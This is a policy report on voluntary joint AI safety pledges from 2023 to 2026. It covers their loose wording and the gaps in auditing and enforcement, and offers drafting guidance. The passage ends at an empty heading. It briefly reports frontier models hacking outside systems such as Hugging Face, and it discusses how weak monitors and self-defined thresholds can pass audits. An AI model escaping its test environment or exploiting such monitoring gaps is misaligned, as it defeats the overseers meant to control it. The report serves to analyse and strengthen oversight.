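# Joint AI safety pledges by companies: how vague wording weakens them, how to write ones that hold, and what breaking them costs

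## What a joint safety pledge is and why companies sign one

A joint AI safety pledge is a set of voluntary safety promises that several AI companies sign together, often with a government or another institution as host. Since July 2023, the largest AI developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed three prominent pledges, one at the White House under President Biden, one at a summit in Seoul, and one at the White House under President Trump. The promises cover steps such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, protecting it from theft, and telling the public what it can and cannot do.

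People often confuse joint pledges with company safety frameworks. A framework is one company's published policy on how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The first ones appeared in September 2023, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. A company writes its own framework and can change it without anyone else's agreement. Frameworks became linked to joint pledges in Seoul, where the signatories jointly promised that each would publish one.

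A joint pledge differs from a contract because it usually gives nobody the right to go to court if a company breaks it. It also differs from an industry standard, which is a technical specification that engineers can build to and inspectors can test against, though a pledge may rely on one. The 2023 White House signatories promised to help people tell when AI had made a picture or a recording, and to work with standards bodies on the method. The American National Standards Institute put this point at the top of its notice, *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023). The technical detail is in a separate document, an industry coalition's Content Credentials standard, which many of the companies follow.

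A law applies to companies whether or not they agreed to it, and it normally carries penalties. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, cite the European Union's AI Act as the clear example of the mandatory approach. They point out that voluntary measures carry no penalty for noncompliance, so a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, or keep only some of its commitments.

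Most of the promises cover only frontier models, meaning those at or near the most capable level of their time, but the definition has changed between pledges. The July 2023 pledge covered models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, singled out this definition as notable for a White House announcement. On a literal reading, a company whose next model merely caught up with GPT-4 had promised nothing about it. When more companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model that the signing company itself had produced. The Seoul signatories chose general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A middling company's best new model could therefore fall under the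 September 2023 version but outside the Seoul one.

### The pledges from 2023 to 2026

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced eight promises by seven companies on safety, security and trust. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, holds the fact sheet as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024 after launching Apple Intelligence.

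The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the AI Seoul Summit, which Britain and South Korea co-hosted. A UK government press release of 21 May 2024, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, lists sixteen signatories. Four more joined just before the next summit, in Paris, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025).

On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The companies agreed to four layers of internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

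The Dumfries House Principles, published on 4 December 2026, are a borderline case. They came out of a September meeting that King Charles convened in Scotland, and they state in general terms that AI should serve people and humans should stay accountable. *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026), the announcement by the Ditchley Foundation, which ran the discussions, lists companies as contributors but lists no signatories. Strictly, the principles are a statement and not a joint pledge, because no company has signed a promise.

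| Date | Pledge | Companies | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Wang and colleagues |
| September 2023 | White House commitments, second round | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Wang and colleagues |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai | UK government |
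| July 2024 | White House commitments, third round | Apple | Wang and colleagues |
| February 2025 | Seoul commitments, later additions | 01.ai, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | MLex |
| September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Mascellino |
| December 2026 | Dumfries House Principles | No signatories; contributors from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others | Ditchley Foundation |

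Five companies have signed all three pledges: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Chinese developers have signed only the Seoul pledge. Microsoft and Amazon signed in 2023 and 2024 but did not sign the 2026 accord.

### Why companies sign

Companies rarely publish their real reasons for signing, so outsiders have to infer them from incentives, timing and executives' statements on the day they sign.

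The most obvious motive for signing a pledge is good press. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) lists reputation among the incentives for safety research, because a company that looks careful will probably attract talented staff and customers more easily, and may suffer less if one of its models is later involved in a serious incident. Safety research is expensive, and signing a pledge presumably earns some of the same goodwill for much less money. The signatories of the 2026 accord could use that goodwill, since Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology when he spoke at the White House. Companies can sometimes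 get coverage without signing anything, as they did when The Straits Times, Singapore's main daily, reported on the Dumfries House event in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Pressure from staff probably works in the same way. If safety-minded researchers can choose their employer, a company has some reason to be seen on the list of signatories. This is an inference from the incentive to attract talent, not a documented case of employees pushing a company to sign.

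Pressure from governments is better documented. Two months before the July 2023 announcement, the White House called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to stress their responsibility. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes similar pressure behind the 2026 accord, which President Trump "extracted" from executives seated around a single table. An executive who declined in that setting would make news.

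Regulation also gives companies two different reasons to sign. The cynical one is to fend it off. In mid-September 2026, Congress had before it dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The accord followed two weeks later. It created no new legal requirements, and Trump told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely settled. This sequence fits the cynical reading but doesn't prove it, since companies can have several reasons to accept a president's invitation.

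The other reason companies sign is to prepare for rules they expect anyway. A pledge lets them try out testing and reporting before a regulator sets the details, and perhaps shape those details. The 2023 signatories said they intended to keep their promises until regulation on the same issues came into force. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, said the Seoul commitments helped lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation". Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed the 2026 accord and told reporters it was only "a start". PBS reported in 2023 that some technology executives were openly asking for regulation. But in the same report, James Steyer, head of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, warned that many tech companies have historically failed to keep voluntary pledges or support strong rules.

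Ee and O'Brien left open whether the 2023 pledge would help bring about regulation or block it. It could easily do both, because some of the seven companies that signed may have hoped for a law while others hoped to avoid one.

The last reason companies sign is to have rivals held to the same rule. Safety testing takes time, and a company that delays a release to do it may lose ground to one that doesn't. That disadvantage shrinks if all the leading companies test. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, promoted the Seoul commitments by saying that companies from so many places were "all agreeing to the same commitments". *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models developers racing for dominance in an AI market. In that model, punishing all risk-taking, whatever the circumstances, can produce bad results for society. Letting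 developers choose whether to enter a binding safety agreement, and punishing those who enter and then break it, gives good results in every short-term race the model covers. The paper therefore supports pledges backed by sanctions, from peers or from an institution. The 2023 pledge had no sanctions, and AI companies have mostly not signed pledges that do.

Victor Menaldo, a political economist, argued in Michigan Public's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that established firms like such agreements because they can shape them to their own benefit while newcomers have no say. In *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls*, Hallas (2026) reported a related complaint that the design of the industry's wider safety push would sideline American companies that favour more open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The strength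 of that objection depends on the promise, since a small firm can publish a test report with modest effort but might struggle to run an expensive security programme.

All of these motives are stronger when signing requires little change, as it has for some companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven White House signatories did better than later ones because the promises already suited the way they ran their businesses. At Seoul, OpenAI's Anna Makanju described the commitments as spreading practices like the framework her company had adopted the year before. Such a pledge may still be useful if it brings slower companies up to the level of careful ones, but a signature alone is weak evidence that a company changed anything.

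### Why governments accept promises instead of rules

The main advantage of a joint pledge is speed. Jeff Zients, President Biden's chief of staff, said in July 2023 that government had to "move fast" after failing to foresee the harms of social media, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2023). The White House said the companies undertook the promises "immediately", while the executive order was still being drafted and legislation was only planned. The pledge also had a political benefit. The Washington Times (2023) observed that the administration wanted to be seen acting while Congress debated.

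Pledges can also cover companies in different countries more easily than statutes can. The White House consulted twenty other governments on the 2023 text. American, Chinese, Emirati, French and South Korean companies all signed the Seoul pledge, which no single legislature could have imposed on all of them.

A pledge also needs no vote, so a president who cannot get a bill through Congress can still ask companies to sign one. A pledge may even outlast measures that look firmer. President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody formally undid the voluntary commitments.

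Zients, one of the officials involved, called the 2023 promises "just a start" and said that legislation was still necessary. The danger is that such promises take the place of further action. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action while a company changes nothing, and a government that has announced the commitment shares in the illusion.

### Three questions to ask of any pledge

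A company breaches a pledge when it fails to do what it promised by the promised time. Someone judging a pledge needs to know whether an outsider could recognise a breach, whether anyone would notice one, and whether it would have consequences. It makes sense to ask in that order, because people can't notice or punish a breach they can't recognise.

Some promises make it easier than others to tell whether a company has broken them. In 2023 the White House signatories committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with misuse of a company's products. A company could cut the team in half and still say that it had empowered the people who remained. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. Anyone can check whether a company published one by that date, whatever they think of its quality.

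Detecting a breach requires a verifier, a person or body other than the signatory that checks whether it kept its promise. Anyone with a web browser can check a promise to publish a document. METR counted published frameworks and by December 2025 had found them from twelve companies, compared with twenty signatories. Many other promises concern what happens inside a company, such as who has access to an unreleased model, and an outsider needs evidence from the company to check them. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the 2023 commitments, and apart from one promise on public reporting, the signatories did not commit to publishing that evidence.

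Joint safety pledges usually don't make clear how they will be enforced. The Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets no penalty for a signatory that publishes nothing. In 2023 Zients promised to use "every lever" of the federal government to enforce the White House commitments, but did not say exactly how. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) assesses AI governance arrangements, including the 2023 and Seoul pledges and three company safety frameworks. It rates them as failing on accountability because companies revise their commitments unilaterally and no institution can compel a frontier developer to change, delay or withdraw a release.

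## How loose wording empties a pledge

Whether an outsider can recognise a breach depends mostly on the pledge's wording. A simple way to test a pledge is to try to describe, for each clause, a company that breaks it. If the only company that fits is one that openly announces its bad intentions, the clause has little content, even if it sounds serious.

A checkable promise specifies who has to do what, when, and in response to which risk. It also specifies who checks, what they publish, and what happens after a failure. Drafters can weaken a promise by leaving out any of these or by adding an escape clause. The table gives a real example of each of eight common weak points. The examples come from the three joint pledges and from two later additions to the White House accord of September 2026, which are President Trump's description of the accord and a set of deadlines the companies agreed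 to in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines in full.

| Weak point | Example | What a company could then do |
|---|---|---|
| Soft verb | "Aim to hold a meeting" of a board committee (accord deadlines, December 2026) | Hold no meeting and say that it tried |
| Undefined threshold | Risks that are intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" (Seoul, 2024) | Decide for itself that its safeguards are adequate |
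| No date | Work with an outside auditor (accord as signed, September 2026) | Start in several years |
| No named actor | Thresholds set with input from "trusted actors" (Seoul, 2024) | Consult only people who agree with it |
| No published evidence | Auditors report to a board committee (accord, 2026) | Keep every finding private |
| No verifier | "Invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" (White House, 2023) | Spend a little and show nobody |
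| No consequence | "Morally binding" (Trump on the accord, 2026) | Miss the promise and face only criticism |
| Escape phrase | Assess risks "as appropriate" before and during training (Seoul, 2024) | Decide that early testing wasn't appropriate |

Some of these faults do more damage than others. A soft verb does limited harm when the rest of the clause is firm. A company that "should" publish a named report by 1 March will still look bad if it misses the date. An undefined threshold is worse because nobody can tell when the company has to act. Vague wording also weakens any later legal claim, since courts often treat such corporate statements as talk that nobody should rely on.

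### The four layers of the White House accord

The 2026 accord, formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is a good text to practise on because it is short and its signatories include most of the leading American developers. Basu described it as a one-page pact and "deliberately light-touch". According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), Trump signed it alongside the heads of five of the companies and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

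The companies agreed that each of them "should implement" four layers of controls and audits. Technical standards usually use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations, and a company's lawyers would notice the difference. But the signatories also declared that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", which sounds much more like a promise. The fairest reading is probably that they made a promise but kept a softer verb they could cite later.

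Some coverage made the document sound more binding than it was. Webindia123 reported that it "mandates" the four layers and that companies "must" adopt them. More careful coverage called the commitments voluntary, including Deutscher's *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (2026), The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), and Hiscott and Hendrycks's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026), in the newsletter of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety.

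The first layer is internal controls, in which a company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developers want) during training and after release. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They should also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.

The hacking clause comes closest in the accord to promising a testable result. If a company's model breaks into someone else's server, the controls have failed, and the server's owner may well notice. The rest is much looser. The companies promised "robust" controls without defining the word, and they set no capability level at which a company must act. A company could monitor a model as it gets better at designing toxins, record the results, and still release it without breaking the accord.

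The second layer is an internal team that the company empowers to make sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems. The clause doesn't specify the team's powers, so it might be able to stop a release or only report problems.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before those models hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The report drew on company emails and is summarised in Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It said executives had called for faster testing, and the testing went ahead without appropriate security checks. If that account is right, people inside OpenAI had already noticed the problem. Another team that could notice problems wouldn't have helped much, but one with the authority to delay the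 tests might have.

Under the third layer, each company works with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are operating as intended. This is the most promising part of the accord because it brings in a verifier, but the wording leaves four things open.

Each company appears to pick and pay its own auditor. This isn't explicit in the accord, which names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). But the December deadlines have each company "hire" one, which suggests an ordinary commercial contract. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, so this arrangement doesn't by itself make the audits worthless. But the financial auditors of listed companies work to public standards, publish an opinion, and answer to a regulator that can punish them. The accord has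 no equivalent safeguards for AI auditors.

Desai (2026) raises the same problem in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion piece about what its headline calls a "giant loophole" in the deal, by asking who audits the AI auditors. The question is a good one, although Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assessments, and would gain from stricter rules about who may do the work.

The choice between an "auditor" and an "evaluator" also matters. An auditor normally compares a company's records and procedures with a standard, while an evaluator tests the model. Either might miss what the other would find, but a company that hires only one of them has kept the promise.

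The phrase "operating as intended" may be the weakest in the accord, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company builds a monitor that checks one in every thousand actions its model takes, and the monitor does exactly that. An auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended, although it misses almost everything. Auditors in other fields also ask whether a control is well designed, but the accord's wording covers only whether it runs. The internal team applies the same test, and the board committee relies on reports from the team and the auditor, so a badly designed control could pass all three checks.

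Finally, the clause doesn't guarantee access. An outsider who sees only the public product can't judge the controls on an unreleased model. Trump sounded doubtful about outside inspection after the meeting, telling reporters, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models," according to Duball. A tighter clause would at least give the auditor access, a standard to test against and a date for a public finding.

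In the fourth layer, an independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Directors can have real power here, since a board can normally dismiss a chief executive. But the clause sets no deadline for fixing problems and doesn't define independence. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace the directors who are meant to oversee him. The reports also go no further than the board, so if an auditor found a serious failure and the committee did nothing, the public would probably learn of it only through a leak.

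### Who would act on a failure

The four layers contain no penalty, and the Trump administration announced no way to enforce them. When reporters raised misuse of AI, Trump listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with it. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. The omission matters because a company that quietly skips its audit is more like a business that misleads its customers than like the criminals and spies the FBI and CIA pursue.

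The administration has since started to build what might become an enforcer. Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. In October a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force began work and told the companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quoted the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning has the same fault as the accord, since it doesn't specify what would happen to a company that failed.

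The task force did get the companies to accept deadlines, which the White House posted on X after a meeting in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

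The pledge is stronger than it was in September, when a company could have done nothing for years without breaking it. From January 2027, outsiders can ask each company who its auditor is. The roadmap is the easiest item to check because the company has to announce it. The minimum standards are harder to check because they are internal, and a company could write undemanding ones without showing them to anybody. As Stan pointed out, the pledge doesn't say when the auditors must finish, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, receive the first report in 2029, and still meet the deadline.

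The deadlines also require companies to hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to check. That may be harmless, because audits take time to plan, but an auditor could accept the job without knowing how demanding the standards will be.

### A strong verb with a movable threshold

The 2024 Seoul commitments contain a much tougher sentence than anything in the accord. "In the extreme", the signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep its risks below certain thresholds. *AI safety institutes form network* (Hemmadi, 2024) reported it in similar terms on the day of the announcement. The sentence uses a strong verb and names a clear action. A company that keeps this promise might have to abandon a model that cost it billions of dollars.

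But each company decides for itself when its promise to stop applies. It sets its own thresholds, which the Seoul text defines as the points at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable". It also judges whether its model has reached a threshold and whether its safeguards bring the risk back down.

Two hypothetical companies with equally capable models could set different biological thresholds, one at giving a novice useful help with a known pathogen and the other at helping an expert design a new one. If a model could help the novice but not the expert, the first company would have to withhold it and the second could release it, yet both would have kept the Seoul promise. The promise also doesn't stop a company from raising its threshold as its model gets close. An essay in Fortune (2026) called the companies' internal policies "serious efforts" but noted that "each company sets its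 own thresholds and its own level of transparency."

The Seoul commitments include wording meant to limit companies' freedom to choose their own thresholds. They say companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", explain their choices, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The explanation is valuable even though the commitments only say companies "should" give it, because outsiders can compare companies' published thresholds and ask why they differ.

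The signatories also promised to be open about how they carry out the commitments, "except insofar as doing so would increase risk" or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. An exception for risk makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen could be dangerous. The commercial exception is easier to abuse, because the company itself judges whether the benefit to society justifies revealing its secrets.

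The Seoul text is stronger than the accord on releasing models, because its signatories accepted that some models should never be released, while the accord's signatories promised only to fix problems. It is weaker on outside checks. The accord's signatories promised one, but the Seoul signatories promised only to explain how outsiders take part, "if at all". All six companies behind the accord have also signed the Seoul text, so it would be reasonable to hold them to both. An auditor could then test whether a company had stayed within its published thresholds, a task the accord neither mentions nor rules out.

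### Principles that nobody can break

The ten Dumfries House Principles of December 2026 are looser still. One of their themes is that AI should serve people, and it is hard to describe a company that breaks this. A chatbot that keeps lonely users talking for six hours a day serves them in the sense that they choose to use it, but critics would say it harms them. The principle doesn't help settle the argument because it has no test for what counts as serving people.

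Another theme, that humans should stay accountable, is a little closer to a promise. A company would clearly violate it by blaming its model for a harmful decision and insisting that no person was responsible, but few companies would say that in public. Harder cases involve a manager who formally approves thousands of automated decisions a day but can't really review any of them. A human is accountable on paper, and the principle leaves open whether that is enough.

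The principles also have no signatories, though people from the companies contributed to them. A reader of the Straits Times headline, which says that King Charles "and tech giants" set them out, could easily think the companies had adopted them. If one of these companies later acts against a principle, critics can call it inconsistent, but they can't say it broke a promise, because helping to draft the principles didn't commit it to following them.

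Principles like these can still be useful as a shared starting point for a later pledge. They just shouldn't count as one.

### The case for loose wording

Some drafters of these texts may have been careless or cynical, but there are good reasons to write a loose pledge.

The most practical reason for loose wording is that more companies will sign. The Seoul signatories came from several countries, sold different products, were subject to different laws and had different attitudes to risk. Requiring one fixed threshold, or one country's auditors, would have given many of them a reason to leave. A modest promise from twenty companies could do more good than a strict one from three, especially if the other seventeen are less careful about safety.

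Researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether a model is aligned, or how much it would help someone build a biological weapon. If a pledge required a particular test score, companies might train their models to do well on that test without making them safer. A vague word like "robust" at least avoids implying that anyone knows what the right score is.

Even a good rule can go out of date quickly. A list of tests suited to GPT-4 and Claude 2, the frontier models of July 2023, would have been little use by 2026, when companies faced models that hacked outside systems. Lawmakers have the same problem. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the ideas in an earlier House AI task force report had been "rendered obsolete" by advances in the technology, Duball reported. Londoño, a technology policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned in the Washington Examiner against "rigid rules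 that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits.

The last argument is that companies can tighten a first text later. ITIF (2023), a technology policy think tank, welcomed the first White House commitments partly because governments and companies can create and refine voluntary commitments much faster than laws. Zuckerberg made a similar point about the 2026 accord. "The idea is that this isn't the only thing we will ever do," he told reporters. "It is that this is a start." Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it "a start", although he has pushed for slower development and presumably wants different next steps. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, and they left open the possibility of governments later turning the four layers into law.

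Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

### Which looseness the case justifies

Some critics would reject the accord however well it was worded, because they object to voluntary promises in general. Alex Pascal, executive director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms to Americans is through legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Even under a perfectly worded pledge, the companies would still be racing and could still withdraw.

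The case for loose wording doesn't really address the narrower complaints about auditors and enforcement. Unsettled science is a good reason not to fix a test score, but a pledge can still give the date of an audit, name the auditor and promise to publish the result. Choosing a date doesn't require a research breakthrough, as the companies showed when they accepted five deadlines about nine weeks after signing, with no scientific advance in between that would explain the change.

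One way to judge a vague phrase is to ask whether more research would help the drafters make it precise. It probably would for "robust" controls, so some vagueness there is honest, provided that each company publishes what it currently means by the word. Similarly, a company may not know exactly where the danger threshold lies, but it can publish its best guess before it trains the model, so that outsiders can see whether it later changes the guess. More research wouldn't help with "aim to hold a meeting". Even if the drafters chose that wording because executives can't order independent directors to meet, the directors could have set the date themselves.

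The risk that rules will go out of date is a good reason to include a way to change the text, but not to keep the text vague. Drafters can put the parts that age quickly, such as lists of tests, in an annex that the companies review every few months, and keep the duty to test and report unchanged. The companies could use the accord's regular meetings for these reviews if they published what they decided.

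The argument that loose wording attracts signatories is harder to dismiss, because firm dates and public audits would probably drive some companies away. But loose wording doesn't guarantee that every company will sign. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the two earlier pledges but didn't sign the accord, even though it was short and undemanding. And if a company refuses to sign because it would have to publish an auditor's findings, the public learns something useful about how it differs from companies willing to publish. A pledge loose enough to include it would have hidden that difference. The argument is much stronger for expensive promises, such as security programmes that a small firm might not be able to afford.

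The December deadlines give good reason to hope that a loose first text will get tighter, but the longer history is less encouraging. In July 2023 the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described that year's commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Three years later, under a different president, many of the same companies signed another voluntary text, and their leaders called it a start. The accord's signatories added an outside check that the Seoul commitments lacked, but they didn't repeat the Seoul promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. The texts have changed a good deal without becoming steadily stricter. A first text is more likely to improve if its signatories set a date for revising it and list the gaps they mean to close.

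Even people who favour light regulation have reason to want public evidence. According to the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño*, Londoño argued that the unpublished voluntary testing framework the White House relied on wouldn't reassure anyone. The same objection applies to audit reports that only a board committee sees. The companies signed the accord partly to give customers and the public confidence in their technology, and private findings can't do much to build that confidence.

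## Writing a commitment that can be checked

The idea that AI developers should make promises others can test goes back at least to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020). Companies were then publishing ethical principles that outsiders could not check. The paper urged them to make "verifiable claims" instead, statements precise enough to be shown false and backed by evidence that someone else can examine. For example, a company could replace the vague "We protect our users' data" with "We delete chat records after 30 days, and an outside firm inspects our logs every quarter." The paper proposed ten mechanisms to support such claims, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find flaws, and better measurement of the computing power that developers use.

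Auditing has developed considerably since then. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on the terms under which outside evaluators should work inside AI companies. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already posted in favour of the idea. Miles Brundage, the lead author in 2020, signed the letter as head of an institute devoted to AI verification. The letter recommends AEF-1, a ready-made set of terms for such evaluations. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were among the first evaluators to adopt it. Desai also describes a joint service from the American accountants' professional body and an AI insurance firm that combines a standard security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

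A drafter can borrow from all of this, but still has eight choices to make. Their order matters because a drafter must describe an act before setting a deadline for it, and decide what to verify before choosing a verifier.

### 1. Name who must act

A pledge can bind the signatories as a group, each company separately, or a particular officer in each company. A group promise suits work that no company could do alone, such as building a shared database of incidents. But if the database never appears, every company can blame the others. For anything a company can do by itself, a pledge that binds each company separately is better, and making a particular officer responsible, such as the chief executive, gives one person a reason to ask whether the work is finished. Naming the post is safer than naming the person, since people leave.

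The drafter also has to decide which legal entity is making the promise. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Elon Musk signed the 2026 accord as the founder of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, while the December deadlines list SpaceX. Nobody seems to dispute who is responsible in this case, but a company wanting to escape a badly drafted pledge could move its next model to a subsidiary that never signed. Adding "including its subsidiaries and successors" prevents this.

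Intermediaries can also make it unclear who is responsible. Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the White House task force and the companies will now communicate through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. If a report arrives late, a company could say that it sent the report to the Forum on time. The pledge should make the company responsible until the report reaches the person who needs it.

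### 2. State one observable act

A company can make a safety promise about effort, such as investing in security; about process, such as having an outside team attack its systems twice a year; or about outcome, such as preventing anyone from stealing its model.

Promises of effort make sense for research, where nobody can guarantee a result, but they are hard to check because almost any activity counts as trying. A drafter can improve such a promise by adding a quantity, such as the number of staff or the share of the company's computing power, although a company can still relabel existing work to reach it.

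Promises about outcomes are closest to what the public cares about, but serious failures are rare, so a clean record is weak evidence of care. Suppose a careless company has a 10% chance of a serious incident each year. It still has a 73% chance of getting through three years without one, and its record would then look the same as a careful company's. A careful company can also be unlucky, for example if a skilled government steals from it. And a company that has promised no incidents has less reason to look for them.

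Process promises are the easiest to check because the promised act is within the company's control and usually leaves a trace, such as a contract, a test report or a published document. They are also the easiest to keep without improving safety, because a company can perform the act badly. For example, a company might promise to test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. If it tests the public version, which has been trained to refuse such requests, the model will refuse and get a low score. The company will have kept its promise, but the test shows little about what the model could do for someone who got around the refusals.

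The best approach is usually to promise a process, set a minimum standard for its quality, and link it to some nearer outcome. For the biological test, the company could promise to use a version of the model without refusal training, give testers a set number of weeks, and withhold the model if the result passes a stated level. This makes it harder to satisfy the promise with a superficial test, without making the company responsible for what criminals do.

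Each sentence should commit the company to one act. When one sentence covers monitoring, reporting and repair, a company that does only the monitoring can claim progress on the commitment. The verb should be "shall", so that readers can tell whether a company promised to do something or only to try. News reports differ on this for the December measures. By Faisal's account, the White House said the companies "will aim" to carry them out, while the list Stan gave uses "aim to" only for the board meeting.

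### 3. Set the trigger or threshold

Some duties should apply all the time, but others would be wasteful until a model becomes dangerous, so the drafter needs to decide what triggers those.

Holden Karnofsky set out the main method in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place", and the developer delays releasing or even building the model if the safeguard isn't ready. In one of his examples, the capability is walking a novice through the construction of a weapon of mass destruction, and the safeguard must keep ordinary users from easily getting that help. Karnofsky wasn't a disinterested observer, because he is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the first companies to adopt such a policy.

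The promise is attractive because it requires little of its signers until the danger appears. Someone who expects dangerous models next year can sign the same sentence as someone who expects them in twenty years, since the worrier gets a plan in advance and the sceptic thinks it will never require anything of them.

METR's comparison of company safety frameworks shows how widely this method had spread by the end of 2025. The frameworks typically set thresholds for a few capabilities, especially help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A company tests its models against these thresholds. If a model reaches one, the company must protect it better against theft and add measures against misuse, such as filters on dangerous requests. The frameworks also commonly describe when the company would pause deployment or development because its safeguards were inadequate.

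Three drafting mistakes can ruin an if-then commitment. The simplest is leaving out a duty to test. If a company never tests for the capability that would trigger its promise, the promise never takes effect, so the pledge also needs an unconditional promise to run the tests.

The drafter must also decide what happens when the tests are unclear. The wording "if tests show that the model can help a novice" puts the burden of proof on whoever thinks the model is dangerous, while "unless tests rule out that the model can help a novice" puts it on the company. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter set of protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, though it hadn't established this. Under the first wording, it could have released the model with its ordinary protections.

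Finally, a threshold needs a margin below the dangerous level. If a company tests every six months and acts only when a model reaches that level, the model could be above it for up to six months before anyone notices. A lower threshold gives the company time to prepare the safeguard, but it also causes some false alarms.

A vague trigger is weakest when an expensive model is ready and the company's staff start to argue about what the words mean. The December measures could have this problem, since they concern how models behave in "critical areas," a term that, as Faisal noted, nobody has defined.

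### 4. Set a date or an interval

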